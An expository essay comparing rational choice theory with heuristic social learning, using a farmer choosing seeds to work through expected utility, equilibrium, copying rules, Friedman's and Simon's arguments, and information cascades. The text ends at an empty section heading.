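# Rational choice and heuristic social learning: when people decide from others' choices and results

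## What it means to choose by calculation and to choose by copying

Rational choice theory and the study of social learning explain people's choices in two ways. In the first, which comes from economics and game theory, people weigh the costs and benefits of each option and choose the best one. In the second, people watch what others chose, or how well others did, and use that to decide, often by a simple rule. Psychologists and researchers who study cultural evolution have done much of the work on these rules. Economists also have their own version of social learning, and the overlap causes much confusion.

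A farmer with one field must choose between two seeds this spring. The seed she has sown for years reliably yields ten sacks. A merchant offers her a new seed that will yield sixteen sacks if it suits the soil of her valley and six if it does not. She can work out the odds that the new seed will suit the soil, or she can look at what her neighbours sowed and how much they harvested.

### The farmer who calculates

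The standard theory of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the theory starts from acts, which are up to the person, and states, which are facts outside her control. An act and a state together produce an outcome. The farmer's acts are sowing the familiar seed and sowing the new one, the states are a valley that suits the new seed and a valley that does not, and the outcomes are harvests of six, ten or sixteen sacks. She gives each outcome a number, its utility, which measures how strongly she prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if she performs the act:

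EU(act) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the valley suits the new seed, and her utility equals the number of sacks. The new seed then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 6 = 11, compared with 10 for the familiar seed, so she should sow the new one.

But suppose six sacks will not feed her household through the winter. Her utilities might then be 0 for six sacks, 8 for ten and 12 for sixteen. The expected utility of the new seed is now 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6, compared with 8 for the seed she knows, so she should stay with it. Her best choice has changed even though her ranking of the harvests and the probabilities are the same, because the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. With these utilities, she should sow the new seed only if she is more than two-thirds sure of it, since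 12 × 2/3 = 8.

The theory does not require the farmer to be selfish or to care about money. Her utilities can reflect a wish to feed a neighbour's children with her surplus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theory mainly as an account of how people should choose, while economists often use it to describe or predict how they do choose. It is harder to explain where the farmer's probability of 0.5 came from. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists imprecise probabilities among four main challenges to expected utility. Someone who has never seen the new seed grow may have no probability to put into the formula, which is one reason to look at the neighbours' choices and results.

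So far the farmer's payoff has depended only on her own choice and the soil, but game theory deals with cases where it also depends on what other people choose. Suppose she and one neighbour both know that the new seed suits the valley, but the only mill buying the new grain needs little of it. The familiar seed is worth 10 to a farmer whatever the other does. The new seed is worth 14 to a farmer who grows it alone, and 8 to each if both grow it. Her best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what she expects the neighbour to do. If she expects him to sow the familiar seed, her best response is to sow the new one (14 against 10), and if she expects him to sow the new seed, her best response is to sow the familiar one (10 against 8).

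A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. This game has three. In two of them, the farmers sow different seeds. In the third, each farmer chooses at random and sows the new seed with probability two-thirds, because at that rate both seeds are worth 10 on average. The reference entry *Game Theory* splits the idea into two conditions: each player acts optimally given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. If both farmers sow the new seed because each was sure the other would not, each has acted optimally but on a false belief, so only the first condition holds.

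Copying would be a poor policy here, because if the neighbour sows the new seed, she has a reason not to. In other games, copying is a good policy. *Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability* reports a 2021 economic experiment in which two workers each decided how many tokens of effort to spend on one unit of a system. When the system needed both units, the equilibria were for both workers to spend nothing or for both to spend six, so each worker benefited from matching the other. When either unit was enough, the equilibria were for one worker to spend six and the other nothing, or for each to spend three. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur, so the players need another basis for their expectations, and what people did last time is an obvious one.

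### The farmer who copies

Now suppose she chooses by copying instead of calculating. She knows what five neighbours sowed last year and what they harvested. Three sowed the familiar seed and got 9, 10 and 11 sacks. Two tried the new one and got 14 and 4, since harvests vary with the plot and with luck. If she sows what most neighbours sowed, she takes the familiar seed. If she sows what the neighbour with the best harvest sowed, she takes the new one. If she compares the average harvest from each seed, she takes the familiar one, which averaged 10 sacks against 9 for the new one.

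Each of these rules is a heuristic, which Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) define in *Heuristic decision making* as an efficient cognitive process, conscious or not, that ignores part of the information. A farmer who follows the majority rule ignores every harvest in the village. A farmer who follows the best-harvest rule counts the harvest of 14 sacks but ignores the neighbour who sowed the same seed and got 4.

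Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that heuristics can be more accurate than calculation, and are not just a second-best for people who lack the time to think. They report that across 20 prediction problems, counting the cues in favour of each option predicted new cases better than multiple regression, which fits a weight to every cue and tends to fit chance patterns in past data as well. That evidence concerns judgements such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate, so it does not show that copying works. They suggest that imitating the majority makes sense when the environment is stable or changes slowly and information is hard to find, and imitating the most successful person when learning on one's own is slow.

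Both rules are forms of social learning, which is any change in a person's beliefs or choices that comes from observing or hearing from others. The people whose actions and payoffs she can observe, here the five neighbours, are her reference group. She could also ignore them and still do no calculating. In own-payoff learning, also called reinforcement learning, a person repeats whatever has paid well for her so far. McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, use a common version in which each option carries a score:

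new score = (1 − φ) × old score + φ × latest payoff

The weight on new experience is φ, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose φ is 0.5, the familiar seed has a score of 10 and the new seed has a score of 8. She sows the new seed and harvests 14 sacks, so its score rises to 11. The familiar seed, which she didn't sow, counts as having yielded nothing, so its score falls to 5. Another formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability of choice. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the probability that she sows the new seed again is about 77%. These values of φ and sensitivity are close to those that best fitted real participants when McElreath and colleagues left social information out of the model.

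Those participants faced a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In its simplest form, a person chooses repeatedly between two options whose payoffs vary by chance and has to find out which is better on average. McElreath and colleagues presented the task as farming. Their 163 students chose between wheat and potatoes over 60 seasons, in four blocks of 15. The better crop yielded 13 units on average and the worse one 10, and the better crop could change between blocks. Students worked in groups of four to seven, and after the first season of each block they could look up what the others in their group had planted the season before and what it had yielded.

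The researchers wrote five strategies as formulas and tested which best predicted 7,900 decisions. The best by a wide margin combined learning from one's own payoffs with two copying rules applied in a fixed order. In this strategy, a student first compares the two crops' average yields across the group and leans towards the higher one. If the averages are within about one unit of each other, the student leans towards the more common crop instead. This second rule was mildly conformist, meaning that the chance of copying the majority exceeds the majority's share. With the fitted values, students would copy a crop planted by three of four neighbours about 90% of the time, rather than 75%. Social information had about a third of the weight in the decision, and the student's own scores had the rest.

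These results are strong evidence about which of the five rules fits best, but none of the five describes a farmer who calculates her best choice, using her neighbours' yields as evidence. McElreath and colleagues themselves expect that an economic model would predict much the same attention to payoffs, because looking them up was free and the figures were exact.

### What she sees and how she uses it

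A farmer who treats her neighbours' behaviour as evidence can use Bayes' rule to revise her probabilities. She multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If she starts at even odds and runs a soil test that is right seven times in ten, a result that supports the claim raises the odds to 7 to 3, a probability of 0.7.

There are then two separate things to ask about any case of social learning: what the farmer observes, and what she does with it.

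| She observes | She uses it by Bayesian inference | She uses it by a simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Others' decisions | Asks what each neighbour must have known to sow as he did, revises her probability that the new seed suits the valley, and maximises expected utility | Sows what most neighbours sowed |
| Others' results | Treats each harvest as evidence about a seed's average yield, allows for luck, and maximises expected utility | Sows what the neighbour with the best harvest sowed, or the seed with the higher average |

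An experimenter can control what participants learn about others' choices and results. In *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments* (2020), participants saw which of four crops the others had planted but never how much the others had earned. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) showed participants others' choices in one experiment and others' average payoffs in the next. In *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information*, Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026) had 240 British participants play a "Farming Game". Some learned about barley and wheat through their own trials, while others picked a player to copy and saw that player's points.

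The column is harder to determine, because nobody sees a participant's reasoning. The two columns also belong to different research traditions. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines social learning as updating beliefs, and contrasts this approach with older models in sociology and anthropology, where people change their actions or opinions mechanically.

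Copying can therefore be a rational choice. The cautious farmer, who needs to be more than two-thirds sure of the new seed to sow it, has no soil test of her own. She sees a neighbour with the same utilities sow it, and she knows that he tested his soil first. He would have sown it only after a good result, since a bad one would have left him only 0.3 sure of it. Her own probability rises to 0.7, so the new seed has an expected utility of 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, against 8 for the old seed. She maximises her expected utility by copying him.

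She may even be right to overrule her own evidence. If two neighbours tested independently and both sowed the new seed, but her own test came out bad, her result cancels one of their good results, leaving one good result. She is at 0.7 again and should sow the new seed. Economists call it an information cascade when people in a sequence each rationally follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

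Calculating and copying therefore differ in procedure, and an observer can tell them apart only when they lead to different choices, which they often do not. Suppose three neighbours each run an independent test and sow accordingly, while the farmer has no test. If she sows what most of them sowed, she picks the right seed 78% of the time, compared with 70% for each neighbour. A Bayesian farmer in her place would always make the same choice. According to *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals*, following a majority is this effective when each person does better than chance and the decisions are independent.

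The two farmers can choose differently when their neighbours' choices are not independent. Suppose that only the first neighbour tested his soil, and the other two sowed the new seed because he did. Each farmer knows this, and her own test gave a bad result. The farmer who uses Bayesian inference weighs one good result against one bad, which gives a probability of 0.5 that the new seed is better, and she keeps to the familiar seed. The farmer who follows the majority sows the new seed because all three neighbours did.

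A change in prices also separates choosing by calculation from choosing by copying. In the case of the single neighbour who tested, suppose the price of familiar grain rises after he has sown, so that ten sacks are worth 9 to the farmer instead of 8. If she calculates, she switches back, because 8.4 is less than 9. If she copies, the new price does not affect her choice, because she looks only at what her neighbour sowed.

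When farmers can see each other's results, luck can lead those who calculate and those who copy to different choices. Last year's two harvests from the new seed, 14 and 4 sacks, average 9, which is closer to the 6 sacks expected in an unsuitable valley than to the 16 expected in a suitable one. If luck raises harvests as often and as far as it lowers them, the Bayesian farmer becomes less confident in the new seed than she was before. The farmer who copies the best harvest sows the new seed because one plot yielded 14 sacks.

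## Whether rational choice theory needs people to deliberate

Economists can use expected utility theory to predict what farmers sow without believing that farmers multiply utilities by probabilities. Many economists treat the theory as a claim about what people choose and leave open how they decide. On this reading, a farmer who copies her neighbour is not evidence against the theory if she sows what a calculating farmer would have sown. If this reading is right, much of the dispute between rational choice theory and heuristic social learning would disappear.

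### Friedman's billiard player

The best-known case comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who considers an expert billiard player in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). We could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges every angle exactly and calculates in an instant. He does none of this, but he would not be an expert unless he could reach much the same result in some other way. Friedman argues that firms likewise behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their goods, and expanded each activity until one more unit would add as much to cost as to revenue. A businessman may say that he simply sets his price at average cost. Friedman thinks this does not test the theory, any more than the billiard player's remark that he "just figures it out" does.

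The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the behaviour it covers, and not by how accurately its assumptions describe people.
2. Competition and learning remove choices that turn out badly.
3. The choices that survive are therefore close to those of an optimiser.

The first premise is a weaker defence of optimisation than it seems. Friedman compares economic theory with the formula for falling bodies, which works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails for a feather. He treats the conditions under which the formula works as part of the hypothesis, and he would reject a hypothesis whose predictions fail more often than those of a rival. By that standard, economists should prefer a model of copying if it predicts a farmer's choice of seed better than optimisation does. Friedman also took the lack of any widely accepted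 rival as indirect evidence for maximisation. That was reasonable in 1953, but it is less convincing now that researchers fit several copying rules to the same decisions and compare them.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Herbert Simon (1978), who studied how managers make decisions, complains that Friedman and others count only predictions about whole markets. He replies that the theory of the firm also has implications for what individual managers do, which researchers can check by watching managers directly. Predictions about whole markets are often a weak test, because very different theories share them. Simon takes an example from Gary Becker, an economist who otherwise championed utility maximisation. People usually buy less of a good when its price rises, and textbooks derive this from maximisation. Becker pointed out that many other decision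 rules have the same effect, because a higher price reduces what people can afford. Suppose that households with 12 coins each divide their money between bread and fish at random. On average they spend 6 coins on bread, which buys six loaves at one coin each but only three at two coins each, so the demand curve slopes downwards even though no household is maximising anything.

### What survival selects

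The second premise owes much to Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), which Friedman cites. Alchian starts from the fact that a firm cannot know which option will earn the most. It stays in business if it makes a profit, whatever its reasons for acting. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving the next day, even though none of the travellers planned their route.

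The same reasoning applies to an industry. Suppose wages rise and every owner tells an interviewer that he has kept the same number of workers. Firms that happened to use less labour now have lower costs than their competitors and a better chance of surviving. The average firm will therefore come to use less labour, as the economist predicts, even though every owner answered truthfully.

Alchian uses random choice only to isolate the effect of survival. In his account, real firms mostly look for what successful firms have in common and copy it. He explains conventional mark-ups, customary advertising policies and the habit of following another firm's prices as imitation that has become a rule. Some firms copy badly and find something better by accident, which others then copy. He compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection. So a founding text of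 the as-if defence already relies on copying by results. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation claim Alchian's paper. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, still use it to defend as-if models while accepting that firms cannot operate as profit maximisers.

But Alchian's argument does not fully support Friedman's conclusion. To survive, a firm needs only a positive profit, not the largest possible one, and it needs to outperform only its actual rivals. As in a race, the fastest wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Competition also cannot select the best method if no firm has tried it.

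A firm may also survive for a long time by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Someone who met only the leaders of those pairs might think they had a method. To tell whether a firm lasted a hundred years through good judgement, one would have to know how many firms started and what risks they took.

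Selection by relative success can even work against firms that maximise their profits. Suppose two bakers share a town. If both bake a little, each earns 10. If one bakes a lot, the price of bread falls, and she earns 8 while the other earns 5. If both bake a lot, each earns 4. Whatever the other does, a baker who cares about her own profit should bake a little, since 10 is more than 8 and 5 is more than 4. But whenever the two differ, the one who bakes a lot earns more. If the one who earns less closes down or copies the other, both bakers in the town will end up baking a lot and earning 4. Fernando Vega-Redondo later proved that copying of this kind can push a market to the competitive outcome, where price equals marginal cost.

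This depends on who competes with whom. Bakers in a thousand separate towns might compete for the same investors, who back whichever kind of baker earns more on average. In that case, those who bake a little will spread, because they earn more whatever the mix of the two kinds. So the claim that the fittest firms survive has no definite meaning until someone specifies which firms are being compared.

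Learning might lead people to choose well where competition does not, and it matters more for individuals. In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, the economist John Conlisk (1996) notes that firms fail for lack of profit, but people seldom die "of suboptimization". A wasteful shopper just lives less well. Conlisk argues that people learn to choose well when they can practise often, get clear and quick results, and face a simple problem that stays the same. A young person planning a lifetime of saving has none of these advantages. Friedman's billiards example worked because he picked an expert, whereas Conlisk compares the young saver to a beginner taking a first shot in poor light, on a warped table that keeps moving.

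### Why the procedure matters

So far, the as-if defence looks sound for simple, repeated choices under stable conditions. Simon's most important objection is about what happens when conditions change, and a small example shows why it is hard to answer.

Suppose three women run ferries on three similar rivers. An owner who charges p coins carries 20 − p passengers a day, and each passenger costs her 4 coins. Her daily profit is (p − 4) × (20 − p), which is highest at a price of 12, where she earns 64. The first owner calculates this price. The second always charges three times her cost, and the third always adds 8 to her cost. All three charge 12, so until the cost per passenger rises to 6, no one can tell from their prices or profits which owner uses which method.

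| Owner's procedure | Old price | Old profit | New price | New profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the best price | 12 | 64 | 13 | 49 |
| Charges three times cost | 12 | 64 | 18 | 24 |
| Adds 8 to cost | 12 | 64 | 14 | 48 |

Competition could not have weeded out the second owner before the cost changed, because she was doing as well as the others. If the cost stays at 6 for long enough, she may learn or go out of business. Until then, predicting her price requires knowing her rule. Economists are often asked to predict the effects of such changes, such as a new tax. Alchian warns that predictions about taxes and minimum wages are less reliable if firms started far from the optimum. The ferry owners started exactly at the optimum, but the optimiser's new price of 13 is wrong for two of them, slightly for the one who adds 8 to her cost and badly for the one who triples it.

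Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, distinguishes substantively rational behaviour, which suits a person's goals in their circumstances however they arrived at it, from procedurally rational behaviour, which results from appropriate deliberation. When a problem is simple enough for people to see the answer, their goals and circumstances are enough to predict what they will do. For harder problems, Simon argues, a forecaster needs to know what information people have, how they picture the problem and what procedures they can carry out.

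He cites experiments in which people had to guess the next symbol in a random sequence where 70% of the symbols were of one kind. The best strategy was to guess the common symbol every time, which is right 70% of the time. Most people looked for patterns instead and guessed the common symbol about 70% of the time, so they were right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The task was simple and the experimenters paid for correct guesses, but people still did not act as if they were optimising.

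Simon proposed that people satisfice. A person forms an aspiration, which is the level that counts as good enough, then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. Aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce.

Satisficing can lead to the same choices as optimising. Suppose the farmer from the first section is selling a horse. Each offer is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 100 coins, and waiting for the next one costs her 5 in feed. If she holds an offer of r, one more offer improves on it by (100 − r)² / 80 on average. This equals the feed cost of 5 when r is 80, so the best policy is to take the first offer of 80 or more. A satisficer whose last horse sold for 80 might do the same without knowing anything about the range of offers. If feed becomes cheaper and waiting costs only 1.25, the optimiser immediately holds out for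 90, while the satisficer keeps accepting 80 until experience raises her aspiration. Simon accepts that adjustable aspirations might lead to optimal choices in the long run. He claims that people can follow this procedure with little information, while the optimal policy requires them to estimate costs and returns in a situation already too complex for them.

### When calculation has too little to work with

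Gerd Gigerenzer, Ralph Hertwig and their colleagues defend simple rules such as satisficing as more than a concession to human weakness. In their view, which they call ecological rationality, a rule is rational to the extent that it fits the environment in which people use it. A simple rule is most likely to beat a fuller calculation when nobody knows the probabilities and there are few past cases from which to estimate them.

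The statistical reason is the bias-variance decomposition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* covers in a supplement. An estimate's expected squared error is the square of its bias (how far off it is on average) plus its variance (how much it changes from sample to sample). Suppose the farmer wants to know the average yield of a seed on her kind of soil. Luck gives single harvests a variance of 9. Nine neighbours have grown the seed, but only one has soil like hers. If she uses only his harvest, she has no bias, and her expected squared error is 9. If she averages all nine, the variance falls to 1, but say the mix of soils puts the average off by two sacks. Her error is then 4 + 1 = 5, so she does better by ignoring soil, even though it is relevant. If nine neighbours had soil like hers, averaging their harvests alone would give an error of 1, and ignoring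 soil would be worse.

A Bayesian would object that the farmer should neither ignore soil nor rely on one neighbour. If she knew how much soil usually matters, she could weight the harvests accordingly, and on average no other rule using the same harvests would do better. This is correct, so the simple rule beats a particular calculation but not every calculation. Defenders of ecological rationality can answer that she doesn't know how much soil matters, and that a precise prior probability would just be another guess. So the disagreement is largely about how often people have good enough grounds for a prior, which depends on the environment and can't be settled by a theorem.

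### Optimising how much to optimise

Many economists accept that people use simple rules and explain those rules as optimal once the cost of thinking is counted. Conlisk traces one version to William Baumol and Richard Quandt, who in 1964 described an "optimally imperfect decision", where the cost of a little more calculation equals its expected benefit. Suppose a rule of thumb loses the farmer 16 coins a year compared with the best choice, and T hours of thought cut the loss to 16 / (1 + T). If an hour of thought costs her one coin, she should think for three hours, which cuts the loss to 4 coins and costs her 3. If the rule loses only one coin a year, she should not think at all.

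This answer is attractive because it predicts that people will calculate more when the stakes are higher and rely on rules when thinking is harder. The experiments that Conlisk reviews partly support this, since stronger incentives and more experience usually reduce errors of reasoning but seldom remove them. The same logic limits the survival argument. If a firm can copy a rival for nothing and earn almost as much as one that pays for analysts, it may survive because it does not optimise.

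But the farmer now has to find the best number of hours to think. Conlisk calls the original problem P and uses F(P) for the problem that also counts the time and effort of solving P. F(P) is often harder than P, so it is odd to assume that someone who cannot solve P can solve F(P). If solving F(P) takes time and effort too, she faces F(F(P)), and so on without end.

Barton Lipman (1991) gives the most careful reply in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. In his example, a person can take $100 or an amount given by a complicated formula, such as nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. Arithmetic already fixes the answer, but the person does not know it. A proper model must therefore include her ways of finding out, such as using a computer, among her options. She may be unsure about those as well, so the model must add another level of options for learning about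 them. Lipman proves that adding levels for long enough (beyond even an infinite sequence of them) produces a set of options that already includes every way of thinking about the options in it. The person then picks whichever seems best to her. She does not work through the levels in her head, because they are steps the economist takes to build the model.

The proof shows that an economist can assume, without contradiction, that people with limited powers of reasoning choose an optimal procedure. But what seems best to a person depends on how she perceives her situation, and Lipman allows these perceptions to be "totally inaccurate". An economist therefore can't use the theory to predict what a ferry owner will do until someone finds out how she sees her business, which is much the same information that Simon wanted. In practice, Conlisk advises stopping at F(P), which he defends mainly as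 a convenient compromise. People might learn from experience how much to think, but only if the right amount stays the same from one problem to the next.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

If economists can assume any costs and perceptions for the optimiser, they can usually find some that fit a given choice. For a test to be informative, researchers have to fix these assumptions in advance and study cases where calculating and copying lead to different behaviour. They have three kinds of evidence.

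Aggregate outcomes, such as market prices or the share of farmers who sow a new seed, are the easiest data to collect. They can rule out a theory when its rivals predict different totals, as in the town where two profit-maximising bakers would bake much less than two imitators. But rival theories often predict the same totals, as with Becker's demand curves. Simon argues in *On the Behavioral and Rational Foundations of Economic Dynamics* that, for this reason, economists won't settle disputes about growth and business cycles until they study individual decisions in detail.

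Changes from round to round are better evidence of how people decide. Suppose that last month one baker baked a little and earned 5, while her rival baked a lot and earned 8. If she expects the rival to bake a lot again and chooses a best response, she will bake a little again. If she imitates whoever earned the most, she will bake a lot. If she learns only from her own payoffs, she will act on what each choice has earned her in the past. One month is weak evidence, since people make mistakes and their expectations are hidden, but over many rounds the three procedures produce different patterns of choices.

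Experimenters can also hide each piece of information and record what participants uncover. A participant who copies whoever earned the most has to see what others earned, while one who follows the majority needs only their choices. Someone who computes a best response needs to know how actions determine payoffs and have some idea of what the others will do. This evidence is clearest when participants know the payoff rules, because a participant who calculates can then work out the others' profits from their actions and has little reason to look them up. When the payoffs are unknown, a Bayesian has as much reason to look at the others' profits as an imitator does. Participants may also look at information without using it, so look-up records are most convincing when they agree with participants' later choices.

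None of these tests can show that people copy when there is nobody to copy. In the first round of an experiment, or in a one-off choice made alone, a model of copying predicts nothing unless it includes another rule for the first move. Copying also cannot explain why anyone in a valley first sows a seed that no neighbour has grown, except through the imperfect imitation that Alchian describes. Expected utility theory does predict what a person will choose on her own, once her utilities and probabilities are known. In a game that strangers play once, it also needs a further assumption about what the players expect, because they have never seen each other act.

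## Treating other people's decisions as evidence

The farmer with a bad soil test was right to overrule it when two neighbours had tested their own soil and sown the new seed. Two papers from 1992 showed that when many people choose in turn and reason this way, they may all settle on the worse option, even though together they know enough to pick the better one.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has some private evidence, called a signal, and all the signals are equally reliable. Suppose 99 of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first. She goes to A. The second diner infers that the first had a signal for A. Her own signal for B cancels it, leaving her with the original 51%, so she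 goes to A as well. She would have gone there whichever signal she had, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. The same is true of everyone after that, so all 100 people eat at A.

If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third would have known of one signal favoring each restaurant. The third diner would then have followed her own signal to B, and the rest would have gone there too. The second diner loses nothing by joining the first, but everyone after her is unable to learn from her signal. Banerjee calls this harm to others the "herd externality".

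### The ball-and-urn task

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such a line goes wrong. Their simplest model can be described as a game with balls and urns, which experimenters later used to test it. Urn A holds three red balls and two blue ones, and urn B holds two red and three blue. The experimenter tosses a coin to pick an urn. Each player in turn draws a ball, looks at it in private, puts it back and announces a guess about the urn. Players earn money for guessing right and nothing for agreeing with each other.

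A single ball indicates the correct urn 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a red ball multiplies the odds on urn A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a blue ball divides them by 1.5. The first player therefore guesses A if her ball is red and B if it is blue, so everyone can infer its colour from her guess. If the second player's ball is the same colour, he makes the same guess. If it is the other colour, the evidence from the two balls cancels out, so he tosses a coin.

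Suppose the urn is in fact A. The first two players can then draw four combinations of balls:

| First two balls | Probability | Both guess A | Both guess B | Guesses differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, blue | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Blue, red | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Blue, blue | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

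Suppose a third player has heard two guesses of A. The probability of two such guesses is 0.48 if the urn is A and, by symmetry, 0.28 if it is B, so the odds on A are 48 to 28, or 12 to 7. If she draws a blue ball, she divides these odds by 1.5, which leaves 8 to 7. She is still 53% sure of A, so she guesses A against the evidence of her own ball. She would also guess A if she drew red, so the fourth player learns nothing from her guess. He is in the same position as she was, as is everyone after him, and an information cascade has begun. After two players, the chance of a correct cascade is 0.48, of a wrong one 0.28, and of none 0.24.

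If the first two guesses differ, the third player knows that the two balls differed as well. She is back at even odds and guesses by her own ball, as the first player did. Each new pair of players can start a cascade in the same way, so the chance that ten players pass without one is 0.24 to the fifth power, which is less than one in a thousand. Adding up the chances over all pairs gives the long-run shares:

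P(correct cascade) = 0.48 + 0.24 × 0.48 + 0.24² × 0.48 + … = 0.48 / 0.76 ≈ 0.63

P(wrong cascade) = 0.28 / 0.76 ≈ 0.37

About 37% of cascades are wrong. A player who ignored the others' guesses and relied on her own ball would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching the others lowers the error rate by only three percentage points. If the players had shown each other their balls instead, the majority colour among 100 balls would have indicated the right urn about 98% of the time.

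The coin toss accounts for part of the loss. In their later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume instead that undecided players follow their own ball. The second player's guess then always reveals his ball, and the share of wrong cascades falls to 0.16/0.52, or 31%. An undecided player does equally well under either rule, so he has no reason of his own to choose the one that helps the others.

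A slightly better-informed player can also make the whole line less accurate by going first. If the first player's evidence is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, the second player follows her whatever he draws, and so does everyone else. The whole line is then right 61% of the time, compared with 63% when all are equally well informed. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones.

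### Why a long cascade is easy to break

Suppose a thousand players in a row have guessed A. Only the first two guesses carried information, so the next player knows no more than the third one did, and the odds on A are still 12 to 7. If the experimenter now draws a ball in front of everyone and it is blue, the odds fall to 8 to 7. A player who then draws a blue ball of her own will think B more likely and guess B, which ends the cascade.

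Even weaker news would be enough, because a player with a blue ball was only 53% sure of A, and a public clue that is right 54% of the time can change her choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fashions and customs that everyone seems to follow can collapse after slight news. It also distinguishes cascades from conformity that arises because others punish deviance or because a technology works better the more people use it. In those cases, each new follower makes the behaviour harder to dislodge.

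### What would let more evidence through

A player who is 53% sure of A and one who is 99% sure both guess A, and much of the trouble comes from this loss of information. If players instead announced a probability that the urn is A, and were penalized by the square of their error, each would do best to announce her true belief. A first player with a red ball would announce 60%, and a second player would then announce 69% with a red ball or 50% with a blue one. Every announcement would reveal the color of that player's ball, and players later in the line would eventually become almost certain of the right urn.

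More options don't always help, though, as an example adapted from Bikhchandani and colleagues shows. Suppose that, under the same penalty, players may announce only 0%, 50% or 100%. With a red ball, the first player would lose 0.4 on average by announcing 100% and 0.25 by announcing 50%. She announces 50%, as she would with a blue ball, and nobody ever learns anything from the announcements. Without the 50% option, she would have revealed her ball.

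Herds also form in Banerjee's formal model, which offers a continuous range of options. His investors choose among assets numbered from 0 to 1, only one of which pays. Some investors have a tip about which one, but it may be false. Choosing a nearby asset earns nothing, so an investor can't compromise between her tip and someone else's choice. Suppose half of all investors have a tip and half of all tips are true. If the first investor's tip is true, the second picks the same asset 75% of the time, either because he has no tip and copies her or because he has the same true tip. If her tip is false, he picks it only 50% of the time, when he has no tip. A third investor who sees them choose the same asset, but has a different tip, should therefore favour their asset over her own by 3 to 2. Banerjee proves that the chance that nobody finds the paying asset stays above some fixed positive level,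 however many investors there are. In a large enough population, everyone would agree beforehand to stop the first few from seeing what others chose.

The urn game also limits how strong a private signal can be, since no ball multiplies the odds by more than 1.5. The economists Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that with such a limit, a line of people choosing between two options can settle permanently on the wrong one. Without a limit, someone will eventually have private evidence strong enough to outweigh the crowd's choices, and the line will end up settling on the right option.

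To see why, suppose each player receives a private number *s* between 0 and 1 instead of a ball, and that this number multiplies the odds on A by *s*/(1 − *s*). Most numbers are weak evidence, but those close to 0 or 1 are overwhelming. Suppose the earlier guesses have pushed the odds on A to 99 to 1. Only a player whose number is below 0.01 will now guess B. About one player in 50 gets such a number if the urn is B, compared with about one in 10,000 if it is A. If the crowd is wrongly guessing A, someone will therefore soon guess B. Later players know that her number must have been below 0.01, so the odds swing from 99 to 1 in favour of A to about 2 to 1 against.

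Even when this result holds, learning can be extremely slow, because the more confident the crowd is, the longer it takes for someone to contradict it. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that no data could distinguish a world where overwhelming evidence is extremely rare from one where nobody ever has it.

People who see how earlier choices turned out have evidence that does not depend on anyone's willingness to reveal a signal. In the urn game, one visible payout would reveal which urn it was, but in most decisions people see results only for options that someone has tried. The same survey describes a model in which one option pays either 1 or −1, another pays either 2 or −2, and everyone sees what each choice earned. If the first person tries the smaller gamble and it pays 1, the larger gamble is attractive only to someone who is more than 75% sure that it pays 2, since 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2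 = 1. If people start at even odds and their private signals are right 60% of the time, nobody is ever that sure, so they all take the 1, even when the other option would have paid 2.

### The laboratory test

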